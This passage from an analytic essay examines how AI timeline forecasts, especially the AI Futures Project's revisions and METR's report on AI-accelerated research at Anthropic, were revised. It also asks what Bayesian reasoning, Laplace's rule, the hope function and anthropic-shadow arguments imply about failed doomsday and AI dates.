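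The physicist also found that the forecasters had used one piece of evidence backwards. They had expected faster growth partly because companies now released models sooner after finishing them. But if older models waited longer for release, progress measured by release dates looks faster than it was. The forecasters dropped the argument. They also agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not show a typical run of their model, and apologised for it. They did not accept the physicist's general verdict that the model was bad.

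The replacement model of December 2025 put the arrival of the superhuman coder about five years later than the runaway version of the old model did. The project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI speeding up its own development. The old model left out the growing difficulty of finding software improvements, and a bug exaggerated the help from half-capable AI. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, the computing power needed for experiments added another, and new estimates of various quantities added the last. Only 0.6 of the five years came from time horizons growing more slowly than in the old model.

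The forecasters were therefore mostly correcting their own mistakes rather than responding to news about AI. Unlike the Millerites' correction for the missing year 0, the AI Futures Project's corrections came out a full year before 2027 began. Lifland had also allowed for such mistakes from the start. In April 2025 his own median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's median of December 2028.

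### What the newspapers compared

Several newspapers treated the new model as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian and others had compared its old modal year, 2027, with new median dates. Some had also attributed a date to Kokotajlo that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's estimates.

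The complaint is correct, but the papers were right about the direction of the change. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later, from 2028 to December 2030. The project is partly to blame for the confusion, since it named its scenario after the modal year and, as it concedes, had not made its old medians prominent.

### How the scenario's own predictions did

*AI 2027* contains many smaller predictions about 2025 and 2026, which its authors have graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 0.65, and most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. A note added in July 2026 raised the figure to about 0.75.

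The average combines very different results. The scenario put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the best score was forecast to rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The 80 percent time horizon was slightly ahead of the trajectory the authors say they had intended to publish, but advanced at about two-thirds of the pace of the one they published, which contained an error.

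The extra speed that AI gives to AI research matters most to the scenario, and it had the weakest result, with only about 17 percent of the predicted progress. This was mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The pace of 0.65 was based partly on revenue and data centres, so it could make the scenario look closer to coming true than it was.

The estimated pace also depends on how the predictions are averaged. If each prediction counts equally, instead of each category, the mean pace in February rises to 75 percent. By August the authors had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions as out of date, which excluded the poor SWE-bench result, and they put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. Some of the improvement may come from that change. They still reported failed predictions, including that China's government would bring its AI companies into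 a single national effort by mid-2026. They called their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, though they wondered whether they had chosen a bad survey to measure it.

### Earlier dates in 2026

At the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote down what would change his mind. He would move his dates earlier if benchmark trends kept their pace, though he thought it more likely than not that the trends would slow within a year or two. He would also count it as evidence for earlier dates if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and as evidence for later dates if it grew twofold or less.

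The trends did not slow in the first three months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, because METR's revised data and the newest models both showed faster growth. He also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, this second change moves the forecast about six months earlier. It is the least supported part of the revision because it rests on his impression of one model.

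In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published that August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded much of what the physicist had said about time horizons. They wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. They added that people disagreed about whether growth in horizons would become runaway, which could change the forecast date enormously. They now preferred to forecast from coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

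In their simple version, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

The first of Kokotajlo's three numbers, the uplift, is the weakest. A METR study had measured uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because of who took part, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. If the other two numbers stay the same, the automated coder arrives in spring 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and in autumn 2027 with an uplift of 4.

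In the full model, the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three. The forecasters admit they may have favoured inputs that confirmed what they already thought, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. The three forecasters still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance that it would come after 2070.

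### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest revision came three months later, mainly because of a METR assessment of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

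The figure comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an anonymous site's summary of the report, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

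In their November update, Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's figures as meaning that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This is consistent with adding 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, to the normal pace of 1. The speedup was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's estimates, the most aggressive of the three sets, their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup of 1.7 times or more in November.

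Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which faster thinking doesn't supply, so researchers' own work has to speed up several times over before overall progress rises that much.

To get a new date, the forecasters ran their old model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was providing about that much acceleration in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later because a slower rise now fitted the data. They also tried several simpler methods, including extending recent progress in a straight line, which gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity, which gave mid-2028. All the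 forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

When a model gives an observation less than a 4 percent chance, the error may be in the observation. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, those figures give speed-ups of 1.24 and 2.6. The lower speed-up would have been far less surprising under the August model. The simpler methods are only limited reassurance, because most of them also rely on data from Anthropic. Outsiders can't examine the best of that data, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The forecasters said they had published quickly and might have made errors, and they reached no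 firm conclusion about why their model had failed.

Other readers of the report also moved their dates earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the AI Futures Project's change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

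### Tadepalli's case against superintelligence in 2027

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely accepted METR's findings, then changed his mind. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, published on 22 November, that people had read too much into the report.

He first objects that the report is evidence only about AI research. A superhuman AI researcher might still need data from medicine, law or engineering before it could build an AI that beats the experts in those fields, and collecting that data could take years. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually do so for reasons like this one, which METR did not examine. The AI Futures Project had described its model's step from research ability to general ability as "very rough". The objection does not affect the 2027 date for a superhuman researcher, but it greatly weakens the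 35 to 65 percent forecast for top-expert-dominating AI.

Tadepalli also thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as an explanation, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more computers. In a model he borrows from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth in experimental computing would by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

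His third argument concerns employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli's explainer had used a figure of 7 to show how AI could account for nearly all the acceleration. He later calculated that a figure of 7 implies Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experimental computing, than give up its best models. He doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues or 30 percent of their team's computing to keep the newest AI. He calculates that this means AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

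The figures of 7 and 1.3 aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI asked about having its newest models instead of GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. The full benefit over having no AI must be larger, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. Still, asking people what they would give up is a better test than asking them for a multiple, because someone can easily answer "12 times" on the basis of one very productive afternoon.

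He adds that Google DeepMind had recently caught up on public benchmarks after he and many other observers had written it off. If having the best internal models gave a company a decisive advantage in research, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. But DeepMind may have had better internal models than outsiders knew, so its recovery is at most weak evidence against such an advantage.

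The objections weaken the forecasts for later milestones the most. Even if Anthropic's faster progress is real and mostly due to AI, it might not indicate when AI will outperform doctors or engineers.

### Recalculation, reinterpretation and changing milestones

Medieval churchmen postponed the year 6000 by centuries as it approached. The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, each time before the date had passed. They gave reasons and probabilities with each revision, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo had said what evidence would lead him to move his dates earlier or later. The movement in both directions is evidence against treating these revisions as recalculation of the medieval kind.

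Up to January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecasts fit the joke that AGI is always the same distance away. In December 2022 his median for AGI was 2027, about four and a half years away. Three years later it was December 2030, almost five years away. Lifland's forecasts don't fit the joke over the longer run, because his median moved earlier, from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 in January 2026.

The record is harder to follow because the project's main milestone changed twice. It was the superhuman coder in April 2025, the automated coder from December 2025, and the superhuman AI researcher in November 2026. Lifland describes the automated coder as similar to the superhuman coder but somewhat weaker, so it should arrive sooner. Part of the apparent progress between a 2025 date for the superhuman coder and a 2026 date for the automated coder therefore comes from the change in definition. The last change has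 the opposite effect, because a superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder. Tracking AGI throughout, with a fixed meaning, reduces this problem.

The forecasters have not declared that any of these milestones has arrived, so none of this is reinterpretation yet, but the definitions leave room for it. One depends on whether an AI company would rather lay off its programmers than stop using AI, a choice the company will probably never have to make. If the forecasters announced in December 2027 that Anthropic had passed this point, outsiders would struggle to prove them wrong, especially with the internal evidence redacted. Surveys like OpenAI's could be used to resolve the forecast if the project specified the question, the group of employees and the required answer before the forecast date.

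### The condition of no deliberate slowdown

The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August the AI Futures Project had admitted that its earlier forecasts were unclear on this point. Its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. From then on, all its dates would be conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible.

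The change makes the dates more useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, because they now describe what would happen without a slowdown. It also makes them harder to compare with the older ones. Excluding the chance of a slowdown makes the median earlier even when nothing has changed in AI, so part of the difference between forecasts made before and after August may come from the new condition, though the project doesn't say how much.

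The forecasters also want the condition to fail. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that they were calling for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, and Thomas Larsen, an author of *AI 2027*, spoke of developing superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In November they wrote that if a superhuman AI researcher was coming in 2027, the industry urgently needed to pause or slow down. If governments and companies did so, the forecast would never be tested, which the forecasters would regard as a success.

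This awkwardly resembles Dorothy Martin's message that her group had persuaded God to call off the flood. Her followers could take the absence of a flood as proof that their work had mattered, and forecasters whose date fails after a slowdown could say much the same. But nobody could observe whether God had changed his mind, whereas a slowdown leaves evidence, such as postponed training runs, unused computers and signed agreements. Outsiders can also argue about how much delay it caused.

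The forecasters could use the word "substantial" to excuse a failed forecast, because people can disagree about how large a slowdown has to be. Suppose one company delays a training run by six weeks and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters could say their condition had not held, and critics could answer that six weeks at one company was too little to matter, especially if its smaller experiments had continued.

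The forecasters could close most of this loophole by estimating the delay from each slowdown when it happens and adding the total to the deadline. Pauses that delayed progress by three months in all would move the deadline from the end of December 2027 to the end of March 2028. A treaty that halted large training runs for years would void the forecast, and no later outcome could show whether the 2027 date had been right.

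## What probability theory allows a run of failed dates to prove

If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, somebody will add that year to the list of failed dates that already includes Anno Mundi 6000 and Harold Camping's 21 May 2011. Deciding how much such a list should lower confidence in the next AI date is partly a probability problem, and parts of that problem have exact answers.

### Bayes' rule applied to the old dates

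Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A 30 percent chance, for example, is the same as odds of 3 to 7. To take account of new evidence, one multiplies the odds by a fraction called the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

If the evidence is equally likely whether the AI date is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Failed end-of-the-world dates therefore count against an AI date only to the extent that they are more likely if that date is wrong than if it is right.

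Suppose a reader gives transformative AI a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2035, then learns that under one old scheme the world should have ended in 801. The world's survival past 801 is equally likely whether or not transformative AI arrives by 2035, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's estimate should stay at 30 percent. Two hundred more failed dates of this kind would also leave it unchanged.

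*Memetic Judo #1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the argument from failed prophets "technically a valid (yet, I argue, weak) point", because it only extrapolates a past trend. Bayes' rule requires a link between the old predictions and the new one, which the argument lacks. The link usually proposed is that both come from the same habit of mind. Palladium suggests such a habit when it says that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". *Consider chilling out in 2028*, another forum post, offers a psychological account of people whose old emotional pain makes the whole world look horrifying, and who confirm one another's horror when they meet.

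Invented numbers show how much difference a link could make.

| | AI dates come from a general habit of predicting upheaval | AI dates come from evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's belief before learning of the failed end-dates | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that transformative AI arrives by 2035 | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that history would contain so many failed end-dates | 90% | 30% |

The reader starts with the same 30 percent, the average of 10 and 50. The failed dates are three times as likely if people have the habit, so the reader's probability that they do rises from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of transformative AI by 2035 falls to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20 percent. Its odds have fallen from 3:7 to 1:4, so the likelihood ratio this time was about 0.58 instead of 1.

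No further run of failures could push the figure below 10 percent. Even complete proof that people habitually predict upheaval would only show that the forecasts contain no information, because the habit doesn't make upheaval less likely. The reader would then return to the probability they would have given transformative AI without hearing any forecasts.

The calculation also depends on how closely AI forecasters fit the habit of always expecting the end soon. The conference researchers fit it poorly, since they put high-level machine intelligence decades away and their forecasts on mathematics proved far too late. The argument applies better to someone who picked a date for AI first and has changed their reasons for it several times since.

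Some critics rely instead on the similarity between AI risk and older apocalyptic stories. The blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* answers a version of this argument by Ryan Briggs, who commented below it that the AI risk claim closely matches messianic prophecy in a modern, secular form. Briggs also passed on a good reply from a reader, Jason Wagner. If AI were a real but unfamiliar danger, people would still describe it through the stories they already knew. The similarity would then be nearly as probable if the danger is real as if it is imaginary, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

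### A forecaster's own lapsed dates

A forecaster's failed dates are evidence about the next one even without a theory about human nature, and how much they matter depends on how confident the forecaster was. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander considers two theories about whether Russia will use a nuclear weapon when Ukraine receives a new kind of weapon. The chance is 2 percent each time under the first theory and zero under the second. Suppose someone believes the two equally, and then three deliveries pass without a nuclear attack. The probability of that outcome under the first theory was 0.98³, or 94 percent, so belief in it falls only from 50 to 48.5 percent.

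Alexander also tries assigning a 90 percent chance to each warning from the pundit who says before every election that it will end democracy. If the pundit's theory were right, the chance of three normal elections in a row would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. After three such elections, belief in the pundit should fall from 50 percent to about 0.1 percent.

Most published AI dates fall between these cases. Suppose a forecaster gave the event a 20 percent chance of happening in 2027 and a sceptic gave it almost none. If 2027 passes without the event, someone who trusted them equally should modestly lower their trust in the forecaster, from 50 percent to 44, and raise their trust in the sceptic to 56.

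### Laplace's rule of succession

One can also ignore the forecasters and use the long wait for AI to estimate the chance that it will arrive in the years ahead. The oldest method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before any trials, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

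After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a chance of 1/(n + 2). It is as if the observer had also seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The chance of m further failures in a row is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1)

Each numerator cancels the denominator of the fraction before it, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in m further trials is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

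AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as a failed attempt to build AGI, n is 70 in 2026, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12 percent. But someone could argue that serious attempts began only in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests by a wide margin. Then n is 14 and the chance is 10/25, or 40 percent.

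Neither figure supports the view that seventy years of failure make AGI a remote possibility. Under this rule, the chance of AGI within the next ten years would fall below 1 percent only after nearly a thousand years without it.

Each trial here is a year of research, not a prediction. AGI did not arrive in 1980, and that counts as one failure whether only Herbert Simon had predicted it for that year or a thousand people had. Simon's failed prediction is evidence about him and his methods. Counting failed predictions as additional trials would count the same years twice.

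### Where the start date and the first trial come in

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson began with Laplace's rule and found it far too optimistic. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. After 64 years of failure, the rule gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. But it would also have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Counting trials in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 percent, although nothing about AI has changed.

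Davidson's remedy is to use general knowledge about ambitious projects to choose the chance of success in the first year, called the first-trial probability. In the version he prefers, if that chance is 1/N, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(N + n) in the next year and m/(N + n + m − 1) within the next m years. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The table applies this formula to the ten years after 2026.

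| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Under Laplace's rule, changing the start date more than triples the answer. Davidson favours a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. In that range the start date matters much less, and the answer depends mostly on the first-trial probability.

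It is also very hard to estimate. Davidson listed 11 technologies that scientists thought feasible, set out to build and eventually completed, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out abandoned projects. He considers all his arguments on this point fairly weak, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

In this version of the model, a first-trial probability of 1/300 amounts to an even chance of success within 299 years. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of the report, objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. That is a fair criticism of the term, but people can at least argue about whether an even chance within 299 years would have been a sensible expectation in 1956.

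Davidson also tried counting trials by the growth of the research effort instead of by the calendar. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4 percent to 8 percent when he counted researchers' work, and to 15 percent when he counted the computing power used in the largest systems. Both inputs were growing fast, so he expected a large share of the trials to fall in the next few years. His overall estimate was 8 percent, with a range of 1 to 18 percent.

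In this model, the failure so far is weak evidence. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, seventy years without AGI lower the chance for the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Davidson concludes that anyone who put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5 percent must have thought from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, since the wait alone could not have brought their estimate that low.

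These figures are starting points rather than forecasts. Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. The table also leaves out the progress AI has made since, so the figures in its lower rows are probably too low today.

### The hope function

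Under Laplace's rule, each failure makes the event a little less likely in the next year. But if the event can happen only within a limited period, a failure can make it more likely in the next year. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) explains this with a lost letter. There is an 80 percent chance that the letter is in a desk, where it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. The searcher opens the drawers one by one.

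The letter can be treated as being in one of ten equally likely places, eight in the desk and two elsewhere. After four drawers have been searched and found empty, six places remain, four of them in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80 percent to 67 percent (4/6), while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10 percent to 17 percent (1/6).

The same arithmetic applies to a forecaster who gives an event a 10 percent chance in each of the next eight years and a 20 percent chance of never happening.

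| Empty years so far | Chance that the event ever happens | Chance that it happens next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

A lapsed date can therefore make it rational both to doubt the event more and to expect it sooner. After four years, a sceptic who says the forecast looks weaker is right, and so is a believer who says next year is more dangerous than this one was.

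Most people find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave versions of the problem to 61 students. Only 12 saw that the long-term chance falls while the short-term chance rises, and nobody given the numerical version worked out the right figures. In two-thirds of the answers, the student kept one number fixed, either the 80 percent for the desk or the 10 percent for each drawer. When the researchers redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of a new group got it right. None of that group could then solve the same problem about a late-night bus.

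Falk and colleagues take a more dangerous case from a novel by Graham Greene. A rich man invites six guests to pull Christmas crackers from a barrel and tells them that five contain cheques and one contains a bomb. If a guest thinks there is an even chance that the bomb is a hoax, the first cracker carries a risk of 1 in 12. Five safe crackers are good evidence that the host was lying, since they lower the chance that a bomb exists from 1 in 2 to 1 in 7. But they are a bad reason to pull the sixth cracker, which now carries the full 1 in 7 risk because any bomb must be in it.

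The hope function applies only if the number of drawers is limited. A forecaster might have a reason to expect a limit for AI. For instance, if companies can't keep multiplying their spending on computers for many more years, transformative AI may have to arrive during the boom or else take much longer. Without such a reason, the chance that it arrives in the next year need not rise as earlier years pass without it. The number of drawers also has to stay fixed, so the hope function no longer applies if a forecaster finds the eighth drawer empty and adds a ninth, as Camping did with his dates.

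Confidence can fall in every empty year without the forecaster making a mistake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a good Bayesian shouldn't be able to predict which way their own view will move. He has in mind people who become more worried about AI each time a company releases a better model, though they could have seen the improvement coming. In the table, however, the possible rise and fall average out to no change. Before the first year there is a 10 percent chance that the event happens, which would raise the 80 percent to 100, and a 90 percent chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to about 78. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 80, because the likely fall is small and the unlikely rise is large. A forecaster is at fault when their date slips further than this arithmetic allows, year after year, because a forecaster who can see that coming should already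 have chosen a later date.

### The choice of past cases

Laplace's rule gives very different probabilities for the same AI date, depending on what one counts as a trial. If each of 200 failed end-dates is a trial, the next dated prediction has a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about half a percent. If each year of AI research is a trial, the chance of transformative AI within ten years is 12 percent. Statisticians call the set of past cases a reference class, and no formula determines which one is right.

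Failed end-dates are an odd class to count because the total depends on how many dates each prophet set. Camping's 12 dates could count as 12 failures or as one mistake. If they count as 12, each new failed date from a radio preacher should lower our estimate of the probability of transformative AI, which is absurd.

Technology forecasts are more like AI dates than end-of-the-world dates are, because engineers were trying to make the predicted thing happen. These forecasts include large errors in both directions. A computer became chess champion thirty years later than Simon and Newell predicted, and AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 28 years before the median date surveyed researchers gave for a result of that kind. This record is a reason to spread a forecast over more years, but not to move all of it later.

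Warnings that people acted on form another class, and the year 2000 computer problem is the best-known example. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many systems would treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers could show the fault in advance by setting a computer's clock forward. Companies and governments spent some hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and New Year's Day 2000 passed with few serious failures. Lists of failed doomsdays often include the year 2000 problem.

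A quiet New Year was likely if the warnings were exaggerated, but also if they were correct and the repairs worked. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the quiet alone proves little about the warnings. Cases without repairs are more useful. In Sheffield, a hospital program miscalculated women's ages after the date change, and about 150 women were wrongly told that they had a low risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome. However, countries such as Italy prepared late and still had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But they may also have depended less on old systems, and they benefited from software that companies elsewhere had repaired.

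A failed AI date is comparable to the year 2000 problem only if people worked to prevent the predicted event. If companies spend 2027 trying as hard as they can to automate research with AI and do not succeed, prevention cannot explain why the forecast failed.

### Why nobody records a fulfilled extinction date

Prevention can hide whether a warning was right, and so can extinction. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* describes two hypothetical civilisations, one that deflects asteroids and one that ignores them. The second judges its policy a success for as long as it survives, and if an asteroid wipes it out, nobody is left to correct that judgment.

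*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies the same reasoning to prophecy. People can discover that a prophet of extinction was wrong, but no one would survive to discover that one was right, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

The post takes the idea from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, who worked it out for natural disasters. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period and Q the chance that people survive one. Among worlds that still have people in them, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

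PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a planet has a 0.5 chance of a huge volcanic eruption (P) and its inhabitants have a 0.1 chance of surviving one (Q). Of 200 such planets, 100 have no eruption and keep their inhabitants. The other 100 have an eruption, and 10 of those keep their inhabitants. Only 10 of the 110 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, therefore have an eruption in their records. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q falls towards zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record is no guide to the chance of a disaster that nobody could survive.

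The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, arguing that it leaves out the evidence survival provides. Deadly planets lose most of their people, so being alive to ask the question suggests a safer planet. This lowers the estimated danger by exactly as much as the missing catastrophes should raise it.

We can see the cancellation by adding 200 calm planets, each with only a 5 percent chance of an eruption. Ten have an eruption and one of those survives, as do the 190 without an eruption. Among survivors who find an old eruption, dangerous planets outnumber calm ones by 10 to 1, which is the ratio of their chances of an eruption, 50 percent to 5 percent. Among survivors who find none, there are 100 dangerous planets and 190 calm ones, which is the ratio of their chances of no eruption, 50 percent to 95 percent.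 Survivors can therefore reason from their records as they would if eruptions killed no one.

Thomas argues that people on Earth can take its long survival as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare, even though they could not have observed their own extinction. He compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, a Martian who would be alive whatever happened on Earth. Jill can clearly draw this conclusion from Earth's survival. Jack knows everything relevant that Jill knows, so he should draw it too.

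A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* made much the same case with a biased coin and a tile that may change colour if the coin lands heads. Someone who can count the heads learns nothing more from the tile's colour. Another person replied that people can see either colour of tile but can never see their own extinction. The commenter agreed but asked why this should change the answer, and nobody in the exchange gave a convincing reason. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post whose author is "extremely uncertain", also favours simply counting.

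The dispute is not quite over. Thomas concedes that his argument relies on a contested choice about whether people should match their beliefs to known chances before or after they take account of who they are. Burock (2025) objects to the whole approach in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, arguing that uncertainty about selection can affect any kind of sample and that observers are not a special case.

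The value of failed end-dates as evidence depends little on who is right. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, humanity's survival past a predicted extinction is not evidence that extinction is unlikely, but it is not evidence that extinction is likely either. Their paper focuses on natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists estimate from records on Earth. It mentions AI only in a list of human-made risks, and AI has no such record to correct.

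Many of the predicted catastrophes would also have left witnesses. Camping expected most people to live through five months of suffering after 21 May 2011. Dorothy Martin predicted a flood that would devastate North America, and newspapers in Europe would have reported it. The Montana sect built shelters because its members meant to survive the war. None of these events happened, and that counts against the people who predicted them, whatever one thinks of observer selection.

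The same is true of AI dates for anything short of extinction. If everyone would survive an event, Q is 1 and the formula becomes P / (1 − P + P), which equals P, so no correction remains. If machines had caused an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, as I. J. Good once predicted, people would have been alive to record it. Forecasters whose dates for AGI or explosive growth have passed therefore can't explain the failures by saying that nobody would have survived to observe a success.

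### Conditions for the comparison

How much a failed end-date should count against an AI date depends mainly on four features of the AI forecast.

- A causal mechanism. If the date comes only from a text, a round number or a feeling that things can't go on, the old failures are fair evidence against it. They count for much less if the forecaster names a process that would produce the event and that other people can check is still running. Von Foerster's equation had such a process, and birth rates showed when it stopped.
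- Measurable intermediate steps. A prophet of the Rapture can be wrong only once per date, and only on the day. A forecaster who also says what should happen in each year before the date gives others a way to test the method early, so they have less need to judge it by strangers' failures.
- Evidence that can move the date either way. The comparison is close if the date moves only when it is about to lapse, and only later. It breaks down if the forecaster says in advance which results would bring the date nearer and which would push it back, then follows them.
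- A fixed resolution criterion. Without one, a forecaster can do as Hiram Edson did after 22 October 1844 and find that the event took place out of sight. A written test that outsiders can apply rules this out, provided that nobody rewrites it after the date.
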